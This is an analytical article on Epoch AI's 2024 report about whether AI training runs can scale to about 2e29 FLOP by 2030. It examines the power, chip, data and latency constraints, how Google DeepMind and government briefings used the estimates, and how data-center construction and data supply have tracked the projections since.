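# The 2024 Epoch AI report on scaling through 2030: how it was used, questioned and tested by events

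## What did the 2024 report claim, and who relied on it?

On 20 August 2024, the research organization Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a report on the future size of AI training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs on numbers with a decimal point, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP (a 5 followed by 25 zeros) and were growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use grew in the 1980s or solar power in the 2000s. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI examined whether power supplies, chip factories and training data would allow a run of that size, and concluded that it would likely be feasible.

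Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's co-founder and chief executive, wrote the report with Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil. Roldán is a software engineer at Epoch AI who helps maintain its website and assists its researchers with programming. Three months before the report, he and Sevilla had published a measurement of how fast training runs had grown since 2010. The report extends that trend to 2030.

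Epoch AI considered each possible constraint separately. It estimated how much of the resource would exist in 2030 and what share one company could commit to a single training run, then converted the result into FLOP. The constraint that allows the smallest run sets the limit. Epoch assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can obtain 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. To convert data into computation, it used the "Chinchilla" ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A token is a unit of training data, about three quarters of an English word, and a parameter is one of the adjustable values inside a model.

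Few of these inputs are known precisely, so the report gave each one a low, a middle and a high guess and fitted a probability curve to the three. It also linked inputs that should move together. For instance, if investors spend heavily on chips, they will probably spend heavily on power too. The resulting ranges are 80% intervals.

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
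|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would be 10,000 times larger. GPT-4's training run was itself about 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced rudimentary text, and Epoch AI used the comparison to suggest how much more capable models might become with another increase of that size. It expected power to be the first limit on training runs and chips the second. The 2e29 figure is less certain than it looks when quoted alone, because the ranges for power, chips and data all begin below it. At the bottom of the power range, the largest possible run in 2030 is a tenth of that size.

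### The latency wall

Suppliers can build more power stations and chips, but the latency limit comes from the order in which a training run's calculations have to happen.

A model learns from its data in batches. The chips process all the tokens of one batch in parallel, the parameters change once, and only then can the next batch begin. Inside a batch, the calculation moves through the model's layers in sequence, forward to make a prediction and backward to work out the corrections. Extra chips cannot make one layer start before the layer ahead of it has finished. That gives a minimum length for any training run:

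T = t × L × D / B

Here t is the shortest time that one layer needs per batch, L is the number of layers, D is the number of tokens in the training data and B is the number of tokens in a batch. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so L and D both grow. Raising B helps, but only up to a "critical batch size", beyond which the model learns little more from a bigger batch.

Epoch AI worked this out for 2024 hardware. Each layer involves four successive matrix multiplications, and training passes through every layer twice, for a total of eight. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds for the calculation and 9.2 for sharing the result among a server's eight chips, so a layer needs about 110 microseconds per batch. Epoch rounded this up to 120, assumed a batch of 60 million tokens (rumored to be the largest OpenAI used for GPT-4) and allowed nine months for training.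 Under these assumptions, the largest trainable model has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6e31 FLOP to train. Such a model would have roughly 900 layers, so each batch would take about a tenth of a second, and the roughly 230 million batches in its training data would take about nine months.

But eight chips are far too few for a model of that size, and messages travel more slowly between servers than within one. For a hypothetical cluster of 300 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard for training, Epoch estimated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the ceiling to 7e30 FLOP. Epoch then allowed for the possibility that the critical batch size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, as Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph had conjectured earlier in 2024. If they are right, the ceiling would rise by about a factor of ten. The range in the table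 relies on this conjecture, which Epoch called speculative. Epoch also suspected that real communication delays would be somewhat worse than its estimate.

None of this matters much for 2030. The low end of the latency range is 15 times the headline figure, and training runs that kept growing fourfold a year would need about two more years to reach it. Engineers would also have ways to push the wall back, such as direct links between all the servers, servers that hold more chips, or models with fewer layers. (In some experiments researchers removed up to half of the middle layers of a finished model and lost only a little performance.)

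Distance adds its own delay to distributed training, in which a company trains one model across data centers in different places. The report considers a hypothetical 11,000 km fiber loop joining the main US data center hubs. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each update of the model takes two trips. A 300-day run could still fit in 240 million updates, enough for about 6e31 FLOP. Spreading a run across the country is therefore a plausible way around local power shortages, and the upper part of the power range depends on it.

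### Feasible, if someone pays

The figure of 2e29 is an estimate of what supply would allow rather than a forecast of what developers will do. Whether developers attempt a run that large depends mostly on money. Epoch AI estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted six months instead of three. The report did not address whether companies or governments would spend that much.

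Epoch considered the necessary spending "at least plausible". Developers had been increasing their spending on training runs by about 2.5 times a year, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a $100 billion data center. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI system that could replace much of their labor would justify trillions in investment. An appendix assumes that full automation would make everyone enormously rich, and that a country could bring it forward from 30 years away to 20. With a discount rate of 2% a year, the country should be willing to give up about a quarter of its consumption every year until automation arrives, or some $4.7 trillion annually for the United States. Epoch conceded that these assumptions are aggressive. The calculation gives a reason to pay for a giant training run only to those who already believe in full automation.

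Feasibility and forecast are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. Epoch based its estimates of how much power and how many chips *could* exist in 2030 on what utilities, chipmakers and analysts expected *would* exist. It acknowledged this and called the resulting power figure "arguably conservative", since a crash program might build more. So 2e29 can fairly be read as roughly what one rich and determined company could do in 2030 if its suppliers grow about as they were already planning to, rather than as a physical maximum.

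The report's wording also varies slightly. Runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" in the introduction and "will be feasible" in the conclusion, and the two-sentence summary on Epoch AI's website ends with "We predict 2e29 FLOP runs will be feasible by 2030". All three are about feasibility, but a hurried reader could easily take the last one for a prediction about what AI companies will do.

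### Google DeepMind's safety plan

The most consequential known use of the report is in Google DeepMind's AI safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan describes how the AI laboratory intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

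For this plan, they assume that the technology will arrive as developers continue to feed more computation and data to systems that learn and search, and to find more efficient algorithms. They call this the "current paradigm continuation" assumption, and they consider two ways it could be false. Progress could stall, or a new approach could replace the current one.

Shah and colleagues argue against the idea that AI progress is hitting a wall. They say that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for five more years, and that further growth will keep making AI more capable. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's report for the second claim. They describe it as the most detailed study of the question so far, go through the four constraints one by one, and find that none of them rules out the growth.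 They cite the earlier paper by Sevilla and Roldán for the growth rate itself.

Shah and colleagues' summary is mostly accurate, but a few details differ from Epoch AI's report. They treat campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) as sufficient. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Epoch AI estimated that a 2e29 run would need about 6 GW, and that a 5 GW campus could complete it only if the run lasted more than 300 days. Shah and colleagues also overstate the number of chips needed. They pair 100 million H100-equivalents (a quantity of AI chips expressed as the number of H100s with the same computing speed) with a 2e29 run, while Epoch AI thought that many chips could support 9e29. Finally, they write that Epoch AI concluded the willingness to invest was plausible, but Epoch AI offered this only as an opinion and declined to settle the question. These differences don't undermine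 their argument, because they claim only that continued growth is plausible, and Epoch AI had called it likely.

The choice of safety methods depends on the assumption. Google DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, one its engineers could put in place at short notice, so it favors measures that fit today's way of training models. A learning system needs a signal of which actions are good, so much of the plan concerns "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Because producing that signal takes a lot of resources, the plan adds monitoring, in which a system that needs fewer resources screens a model's outputs and passes only the suspicious ones on for a full check. These methods would be much less useful if the first very capable systems came out of a quite different process.

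Shah and colleagues discuss what happens if they are wrong. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but AI also stops short of the abilities that made the plan necessary, so the failure is fairly harmless. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer fit and the laboratory will have to rethink its approach. Epoch AI's estimate mainly concerns the first possibility, which would do less harm.

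It has some indirect bearing on the other. Shah and colleagues argue that few people will invest in alternatives as long as scaling keeps working. They also give the counterargument that exponentially rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive. A $200 billion cluster would be a strong reason to look for one. The 2024 report does not establish their third step, that more computation will keep producing more capable systems. For that they rely on the past record, and they acknowledge that the future could surprise them.

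### Briefings for governments

Official reviews of AI research for policymakers also used the estimates, but they kept the distinction between what was feasible and what was forecast only for computation, not for power. Reviewers wrote in January 2025 that growth to 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030 was likely feasible, depending on investment and policy, which fairly represents the original report. They also wrote, without giving a source, that the largest runs of 2030 "will need" 1 to 5 GW. That range matches what Epoch AI said one campus could probably supply, and it is below the 6 GW that Epoch AI expected an on-trend run to demand. A policymaker who took it at face value would have thought the power problem smaller than Epoch AI did.

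By February 2026, newer research on AI supercomputers had raised the figure in such reviews to between 4 and 16 GW. The reviewers again cited the 2024 report for chips, and wrote that chip production could allow a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, or 2e30 FLOP. That is about twice Epoch AI's middle estimate for chips and within its range, but it is at the very top of the range for power, so it is weak evidence of what is feasible once all four constraints apply. The reviewers kept the condition that investment must continue, and named doubt about investment as a major reason the future of AI is uncertain.

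### From "can" to "likely will"

A year later, Epoch AI went from assessing whether scaling was feasible to forecasting it. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, argued that scaling is likely to continue through 2030, even though it will require infrastructure of unprecedented size. Owen judged that limited data, scarce power, the cost of investment and changes in algorithmic efficiency all looked surmountable on current trends. The full report, *AI in 2030*, has a chapter on investment, which the 2024 report had set aside, as well as chapters on computation, data, hardware and energy, but none on latency.

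In the later report, Owen also expected that by 2030 this computation would enable AI systems to write scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proofs into a form that computers can check, and answer hard questions about biology lab protocols. The effects on society might come much later than the abilities, and at different speeds in different fields. Software engineering could change quickly while drug development lagged.

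Google DeepMind commissioned this second report, published in 2025. Epoch AI says so on the first page and notes that the views are the authors' own. DeepMind had by then already based its safety plan on the assumption that scaling would continue, so the report is weaker independent support for that assumption than it would be if it came from a group with no such client.

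## Have power and data-center construction kept up with the projections?

Companies have so far built large AI data centers faster than the 2024 report's projections required, and chipmakers have stayed within its projected range. It is less clear that this can last until 2030, because the biggest sites now planned for 2028 fall short of the recent trend.

### Where the 6 GW came from

Epoch AI began its power estimate with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Nvidia rates each H100 at 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth. Each chip therefore needs about 1,700 watts of capacity, and the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).

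A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger than the one that drew 27 MW, but Epoch expected it to need 24 times less power per unit of computation. Chips were doing about 28% more work per watt each year, which gives a factor of 4 by 2030, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of 2. Training runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so a 2030 run would last three times as long and need a third of the power at any moment. It would therefore need 27 MW × 5,000 / 24, or about 6 GW.

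The last of these factors is a choice by developers rather than an improvement in technology. If they finished in 72 days, as Meta did, the same run would need about 17 GW.

Even 6 GW is more than Epoch expected a single campus to supply, so a company would have to connect several sites. Epoch projected that US data centers would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW, with 60 GW for ordinary computing and 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped company might own a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW because growth rates are uncertain. The central estimate of supply was therefore only a third larger than the 6 GW central estimate of demand.

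Connecting the sites takes a lot of fiber because the data centers have to exchange corrections for every parameter in the model after each batch. Epoch calculated that one top-end 2024 network switch would take 4.9 seconds to send them for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. With many switches in parallel, and faster ones by 2030, the limit would rise to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. Epoch didn't expect fiber to be the obstacle, because adding more costs little compared with the chips.

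### Later estimates of demand are higher

Epoch AI returned to the question in August 2025 with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), they estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They kept the growth in computation at about 4.2 times a year and assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. But they no longer expected runs to lengthen at the old pace, because many already exceeded 100 days and developers were releasing new models every few months to keep up with each other. If run length grows by only 10% to 20% a year, power has to grow by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025.

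This is an estimate of the power developers would want if computation kept growing on trend. EPRI did not model the limits on supply, and wrote that it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. Developers who can't find the power might train smaller models.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reached a similar number by a different method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and measured how fast the leading ones had grown since 2019. The number of chips and the speed of each chip had both grown 1.6-fold a year, while cost had grown 1.9-fold and power 2-fold. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, the Memphis cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 MW. If the trends hold, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, with the computing speed of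 20 million H100s, and will need 9 GW of power. Its hardware will cost $200 billion and its buildings about $90 billion more.

Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money were attainable. They doubted that a company could get 9 GW in one place because of the permits and equipment needed and possible opposition from neighbors, and they too expected developers to spread training runs over several sites. Their 9 GW should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier figures, because three of the four authors worked at Epoch AI and Roldán edited the figures.

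### What companies have built

In late November 2026 the largest AI data center was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2, also in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, its computing equipment can draw 1.25 GW, excluding cooling and other overhead, and is as fast as 1.475 million H100s. With Epoch's usual 40% allowance for overhead at such sites, the whole facility would need about 1.7 GW.

That is well ahead of schedule. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in June 2027. If the power used for the largest training run grows from Llama's 27 MW to 6 GW as projected, the largest run in late 2026 would need only 200 to 300 MW. A single run doesn't have to use a whole site, so construction is ahead of schedule but training may not be.

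Growth in power and computing speed also matches what the 4x-a-year path requires. A 200-fold increase in power over six years is 2.4-fold a year. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If run size grows fourfold a year and runs get 20% longer each year, computing speed must grow 3.3-fold a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing speed had grown at that rate since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That match is partly luck, because the computing-speed trend rests on only ten record-holders. When Epoch varied the data within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

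The table shows the largest sites that developers plan to complete in 2027 and 2028. The power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and again leave out cooling. The computing figures are Epoch's projections from June. A dash means neither source has a figure for the completed site.

| Site | Company | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Expected |
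|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | – | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids | QTS | – | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1.63 | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1.93 | 1.7 million | 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2.26 | – | Spring 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1.75 | – | 2028 |

Hyperion would have two and a half times the computing speed of Colossus 2 with only about 30% more power, because its chips will be newer. Records for computing speed can therefore rise faster than records for power.

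A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents for six months. If the record for computing capacity at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that size in early 2029, with more than a year to spare. At the slow end of Epoch's range, 2.3-fold a year, it will reach that size around the start of 2030.

There are good reasons to doubt the faster date. Epoch expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Hyperion then opens on time, it will have about two thirds of the computing speed it would need if speed doubled every seven months from Colossus 2. The gap in power is wider. If power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2, the largest site would need about 4.3 GW by spring 2028, but the largest on the list has 2.26 GW. By early 2029 the trend would require about 7.5 GW for the computing equipment alone,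 more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate.

Some sites have also fallen short of Epoch's projections. In June, Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but in late November its estimate was 770,000. It expected 990,000 at Cedar Rapids by mid-November, but the site was not yet among the five largest. Either builders were late or Epoch had revised its estimates. But OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene reached a million on schedule, and Colossus 2 exceeded the 1.1 million that Epoch had projected for July.

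The 2024 report's projection does not depend on a single site, however. Three or four sites with 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents each would be enough if a developer could train across all of them. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in different metropolitan areas, but such runs are still uncommon, and none is known to have come close to this scale.

### Total power and chips

The 2024 report projected that AI data centers in the United States would have 30 GW of capacity in 2030. Epoch AI's latest estimate of total AI power is also about 30 GW, but it is the power needed to run every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

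The two figures can be compared because both include cooling and other overhead, using nearly the same multiple of the chips' rated power (2.5 in the new estimate and about 2.4 in the old one). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an estimated 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That would make the American share about 22 GW, or 15 GW under EPRI's assumption that the country had half of the world's AI capacity. The 2024 projection started from 3 GW at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, so it implied only about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025.

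Method probably explains some of the difference. EPRI had put world AI capacity at 10 GW in mid-2025, and it can't have tripled in a few months. Chips also go into service some time after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses an overhead of "roughly twice" the chips' rated power instead of 2.5 times, which would lower the American figure from 22 GW to about 17 GW. Even the lowest of these numbers is more than double the projected path.

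Satellite images and permits also indicate that the United States has probably reached the report's 2030 figure or is close to it. The 99 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026, most of them American, had 20.4 GW of total capacity, and in September its tracked sites had covered only 44% of the world's AI computing power. Forecasts have risen accordingly. Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW of US capacity plausible by 2030 when it summarized the EPRI study, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 100 GW if the trend continues.

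The chip projection was more accurate. Epoch had expected manufacturers to make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and the supply of that memory. Silicon wafers were less of a constraint, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. Chips were also getting about 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

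In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the actual growth rate since 2024 was about 2.5 times a year, in the upper half of the projected range. That was down from about 6 times a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The 2024 report assumed that one developer could obtain about a fifth of the world's supply, so a 20-million-chip run would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. That total will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027 if it grows 2.5-fold a year, or in mid-2028 if it grows 1.9-fold a year. Unless production falters badly, the world will have enough chips, but a developer must still obtain a fifth of them and find data centers with enough power to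 run them.

### Can suppliers provide the power?

People who doubt that scaling can continue argue that suppliers will not be able to provide enough power, or that nobody will need so much. Evidence for one claim is often evidence against the other.

The claim about supply depends mostly on how quickly power and data centers can be built. Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times will slow scaling. If the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, a developer that needs two years to build and wants to hold the record has to commit now to a site about ten times as large as today's largest. Power infrastructure can take even longer. Epoch noted in the 2024 report that the last American power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build, that new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and that transmission lines took about ten years. On those timescales,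 much of what will supply a 2030 training run should already be under construction.

Developers have responded by bypassing the grid. Several of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Developers can afford this because power is cheap compared with chips. Epoch estimated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the hardware cost. This added cost would rise to 40% by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient, but even that would not stop a company willing to pay for the chips.

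The International Energy Agency (IEA) has found obstacles to bypassing the grid with on-site power. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a large number of on-site gas power projects, mostly in the United States, many of them still at an early stage. AI data centers also have large, rapid swings in demand that are hard for generators to follow. Data-center operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but such reactors are unlikely to run at scale by 2030.

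Ostrovsky nevertheless thinks that American power supply will probably keep up. If data centers partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual consumption by just 0.25%, existing grids would have room for another 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Partial shutdowns are especially awkward for training, which needs high and sustained power.

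Local opposition is harder to quantify. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near the first Colossus after xAI installed its turbines. Neighbors also worry about their electricity bills, though the evidence on prices is mixed. Prices in states with many data centers often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Developers can try to reduce opposition by choosing remote sites or paying for the new infrastructure. Opposition is more likely to delay particular projects than to stop construction across the country, but a delay of a year or two could push a project past 2030.

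Together, these objections make a single 7 or 8 GW site by 2030 look doubtful. They are much weaker against several sites of about 2 GW each, which companies are now building.

### Will anyone need it?

The energy analyst Amory Lovins argued in May 2025 that forecasts of data-center demand are inflated and that utilities risk overbuilding. Some industry observers attribute the price increase of early 2026 to a grid operator's flawed forecasts rather than actual demand, which offers his argument some support. Texas also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its increase was much smaller.

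The 2024 report's projection for AI was too low, although Lovins may be right that utilities generally forecast too much demand. Epoch now counts capacity from chips that customers have bought and buildings visible in satellite images. Overbuilding would also make a giant training run easier, because companies would have spare chips and power, and fewer customers would be competing for grid power. EPRI noted that companies may deliberately build oversized sites to keep their options open. Amazon's campus for Anthropic could reportedly support one enormous run, but Amazon can use it for other work if such runs prove unnecessary.

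Doubt about demand is most serious for funding, because overbuilding would hurt scaling mainly by frightening investors. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace. Investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US GDP, twice its earlier share.

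So far lenders and investors seem willing to fund the expansion. In August 2026 Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which gives lenders a stronger reason to lend than a demand forecast would. The leading developers also have room to grow faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that they still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise their shares quickly over the next few years.

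That source of growth runs out once the leading developers have most of the chips. They can then expand only as fast as total investment does, and Epoch thinks that continued scaling would require an economic transformation. A $290 billion site would need funding at about that time, and investors will pay for it only if AI is earning far more than it does now or they believe it soon will.

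## Was the report right about training data?

Epoch AI was probably right that a shortage of data would not stop training runs from growing before 2030, but its calculation is not the best reason to think so. Epoch AI assumed that models need less data than many recent ones do. On less generous assumptions, the web would not have enough text, images and video for an efficient run of 2e29 FLOP. Developers would have to make up the difference with synthetic data (data produced by AI models), which the report left out.

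### How much data is there?

The largest known training datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. The supply could be as low as 100 trillion if developers used only existing collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they could also use private data.

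Much of this text is useless for training. The makers of FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, threw away about 85% of their tokens. For its middle estimate, Epoch divides the stock by five to allow for low quality, then multiplies it by five because developers can train on the same text several times. The two adjustments cancel out, so the 500 trillion tokens are about 100 trillion good ones used five times. Epoch didn't expect copyright to shrink the total much, though it might deprive developers of some of the best sources, such as books and newspapers.

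The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Meta's Chameleon model turns each image into 1,024 tokens, but other researchers have managed with 32, and Epoch counted those 32 as 22 text tokens because they come from a smaller vocabulary. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, visual data adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as text. That rate is an educated guess, and Epoch's range was 2 to 290 tokens, which puts visual data anywhere from 40 trillion to almost 6,000 trillion tokens. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion.

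Altogether, Epoch expected developers to have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion (20,000 trillion) tokens by 2030. You can get near the top of that range by starting with 2 quadrillion text tokens and 4 quadrillion visual ones, doubling them to allow for growth by 2030, discarding 80% as low quality, and training on the rest ten times.

### How much data does a model need?

Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so the size of a run is

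C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens suit a model with 25 trillion parameters, and training it takes 7.5e28 FLOP. That is less than half of 2e29, so even on the report's own assumptions text alone is not enough.

More data also calls for a proportionally larger model, so training compute grows with the square of the amount of data. A 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of at least 2,500-fold in FLOP, which is why data was by far the least certain of the four constraints.

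The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters just as much. The figure of 20 comes from experiments with dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they save computation by activating only some of their parameters for each token. Researchers reported in January 2025 that a model that activates one parameter in eight needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, and a model that activates one in 32 needs about six times as many. That would raise the ratio from 20 to about 60 or 120. It could be even higher, because Meta found that the best ratio for its dense Llama 3.1 405B was about 40.

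| Tokens per active parameter | Run that 500 trillion text tokens support (FLOP) | Run with images and video added (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8e28 | 2.4e29 | 820 trillion |
| 60 | 2.5e28 | 8e28 | 1,400 trillion |
| 120 | 1.3e28 | 4e28 | 2,000 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, text, images and video together support a training run of just over 2e29 FLOP. At 120, text alone supports a run a sixteenth of that size, and adding images and video still leaves the largest possible run below Epoch's range. Epoch noted in a footnote that sparse models could use up the data with a tenth of the computation, but it ignored this because researchers did not understand well how much data such models need.

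Developers have also been moving away from the old ratio of data to parameters. Epoch AI found in *AI in 2030* that training datasets for leading language models had grown 2.7-fold a year. If computation grew about fourfold a year, parameter counts grew only about 1.5-fold, so the amount of data per parameter rose each year. Developers often choose this because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. If datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they will pass 500 trillion around the start of 2028. Epoch concluded in 2025 that leading developers could use up all public human text before 2030.

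A lower ceiling in FLOP matters less than the table suggests, because sparse models also learn more from each unit of computation. This advantage seems to grow about as fast as their need for data. A model that activates one parameter in 32 performs about as well as a dense model trained with six times the computation. Training such a model with 1.3e28 FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter should therefore make it about as good as a dense model trained with 7.5e28 FLOP.

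Developers who run short of data can also activate more parameters per token, or train a larger model on the data they have. Epoch calculated that developers might undertrain a model by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth of what it would be with ample data. That figure depends on the Chinchilla formula holding far outside the range of the original experiments. If it holds, a shortage of data would mainly reduce what a developer gains from a 2e29 FLOP run, rather than prevent the run.

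### Can developers reuse the same text?

The 500 trillion figure already includes five passes over the data, so filling the gap with more reuse would take more than five. If the web has 100 trillion good tokens, a 2e29 run needs about eight passes over them at 20 tokens per parameter, 14 at 60 and 20 at 120. Epoch expected the stock of text to grow by half by 2030, which would reduce the number of passes to about five, nine and 13.

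A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues suggests that repeating training data might be tolerable. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that about four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh data, that further passes help noticeably up to about 16, and that the gains end at 40.

Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) is less encouraging. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on the same text up to 16 times, and compared each one with models of the same size trained on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. But at up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth only half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. If the first pass counts in full and the other four count half, five passes over 100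 trillion tokens would be worth about 300 trillion fresh tokens instead of 500 trillion.

In their results, repeated data stays useful for more passes when a model gets more data per parameter. Repeated tokens lose half their value after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. At 120 tokens per parameter, that is about 8.5 passes. If this also holds for sparse models, they need more data but can reuse it more often.

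Chai and Xiong's results also suggest that, when data is limited, extra computation can eventually make a model worse. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts the best result from a model with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, and worse results from a larger model or more passes. But they used a single training recipe, and others may allow more computation before results worsen. The largest model in any of their experiments had 2 billion parameters, while a 2030 model might have 25 trillion.

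Some skeptics think small experiments overstate the benefit of repeating data. A dataset of many trillions of tokens already contains the same ideas explained many times in different words, so another pass may add less than it would with a small dataset. But some facts appear only a few times even in a huge dataset, and a model may need several more exposures to learn them. Nobody has published a test at the relevant scale that would settle this.

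### Can images and video fill the gap?

Counting images as tokens does not show that they teach a model to reason. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI noted that models still did worse on questions about images than on text questions, even when the image questions were simpler. It was unsure whether developers would keep adding visual data after the first large increase. Video is also harder to learn from than text, because nobody can list all the frames that might come next, while a language model chooses the next token from a list of perhaps 100,000.

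The 2024 report gave some reasons for optimism about training on more than text. Models that operate computers need good vision, and in some experiments models trained on both speech and text outperformed models trained on only one. But Epoch acknowledged that there was little research on whether skills carry over between types of data. Images made up only 10% to 40% of the data for the mixed models it looked at, and they would need a much larger share to relieve a shortage of text. The reliance on non-text data is the weakest part of the estimate, because at 20 tokens per parameter the limit exceeds 2e29 only when that data is included.

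### Has anyone run out?

Warnings of a data shortage predate the report. In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, sensibly describes this as a forecast that new text will become scarcer, rather than a fixed deadline. Stanford's AI Index later mentioned the same dates in a passage on "peak data", according to a commentary by Data Stewards.

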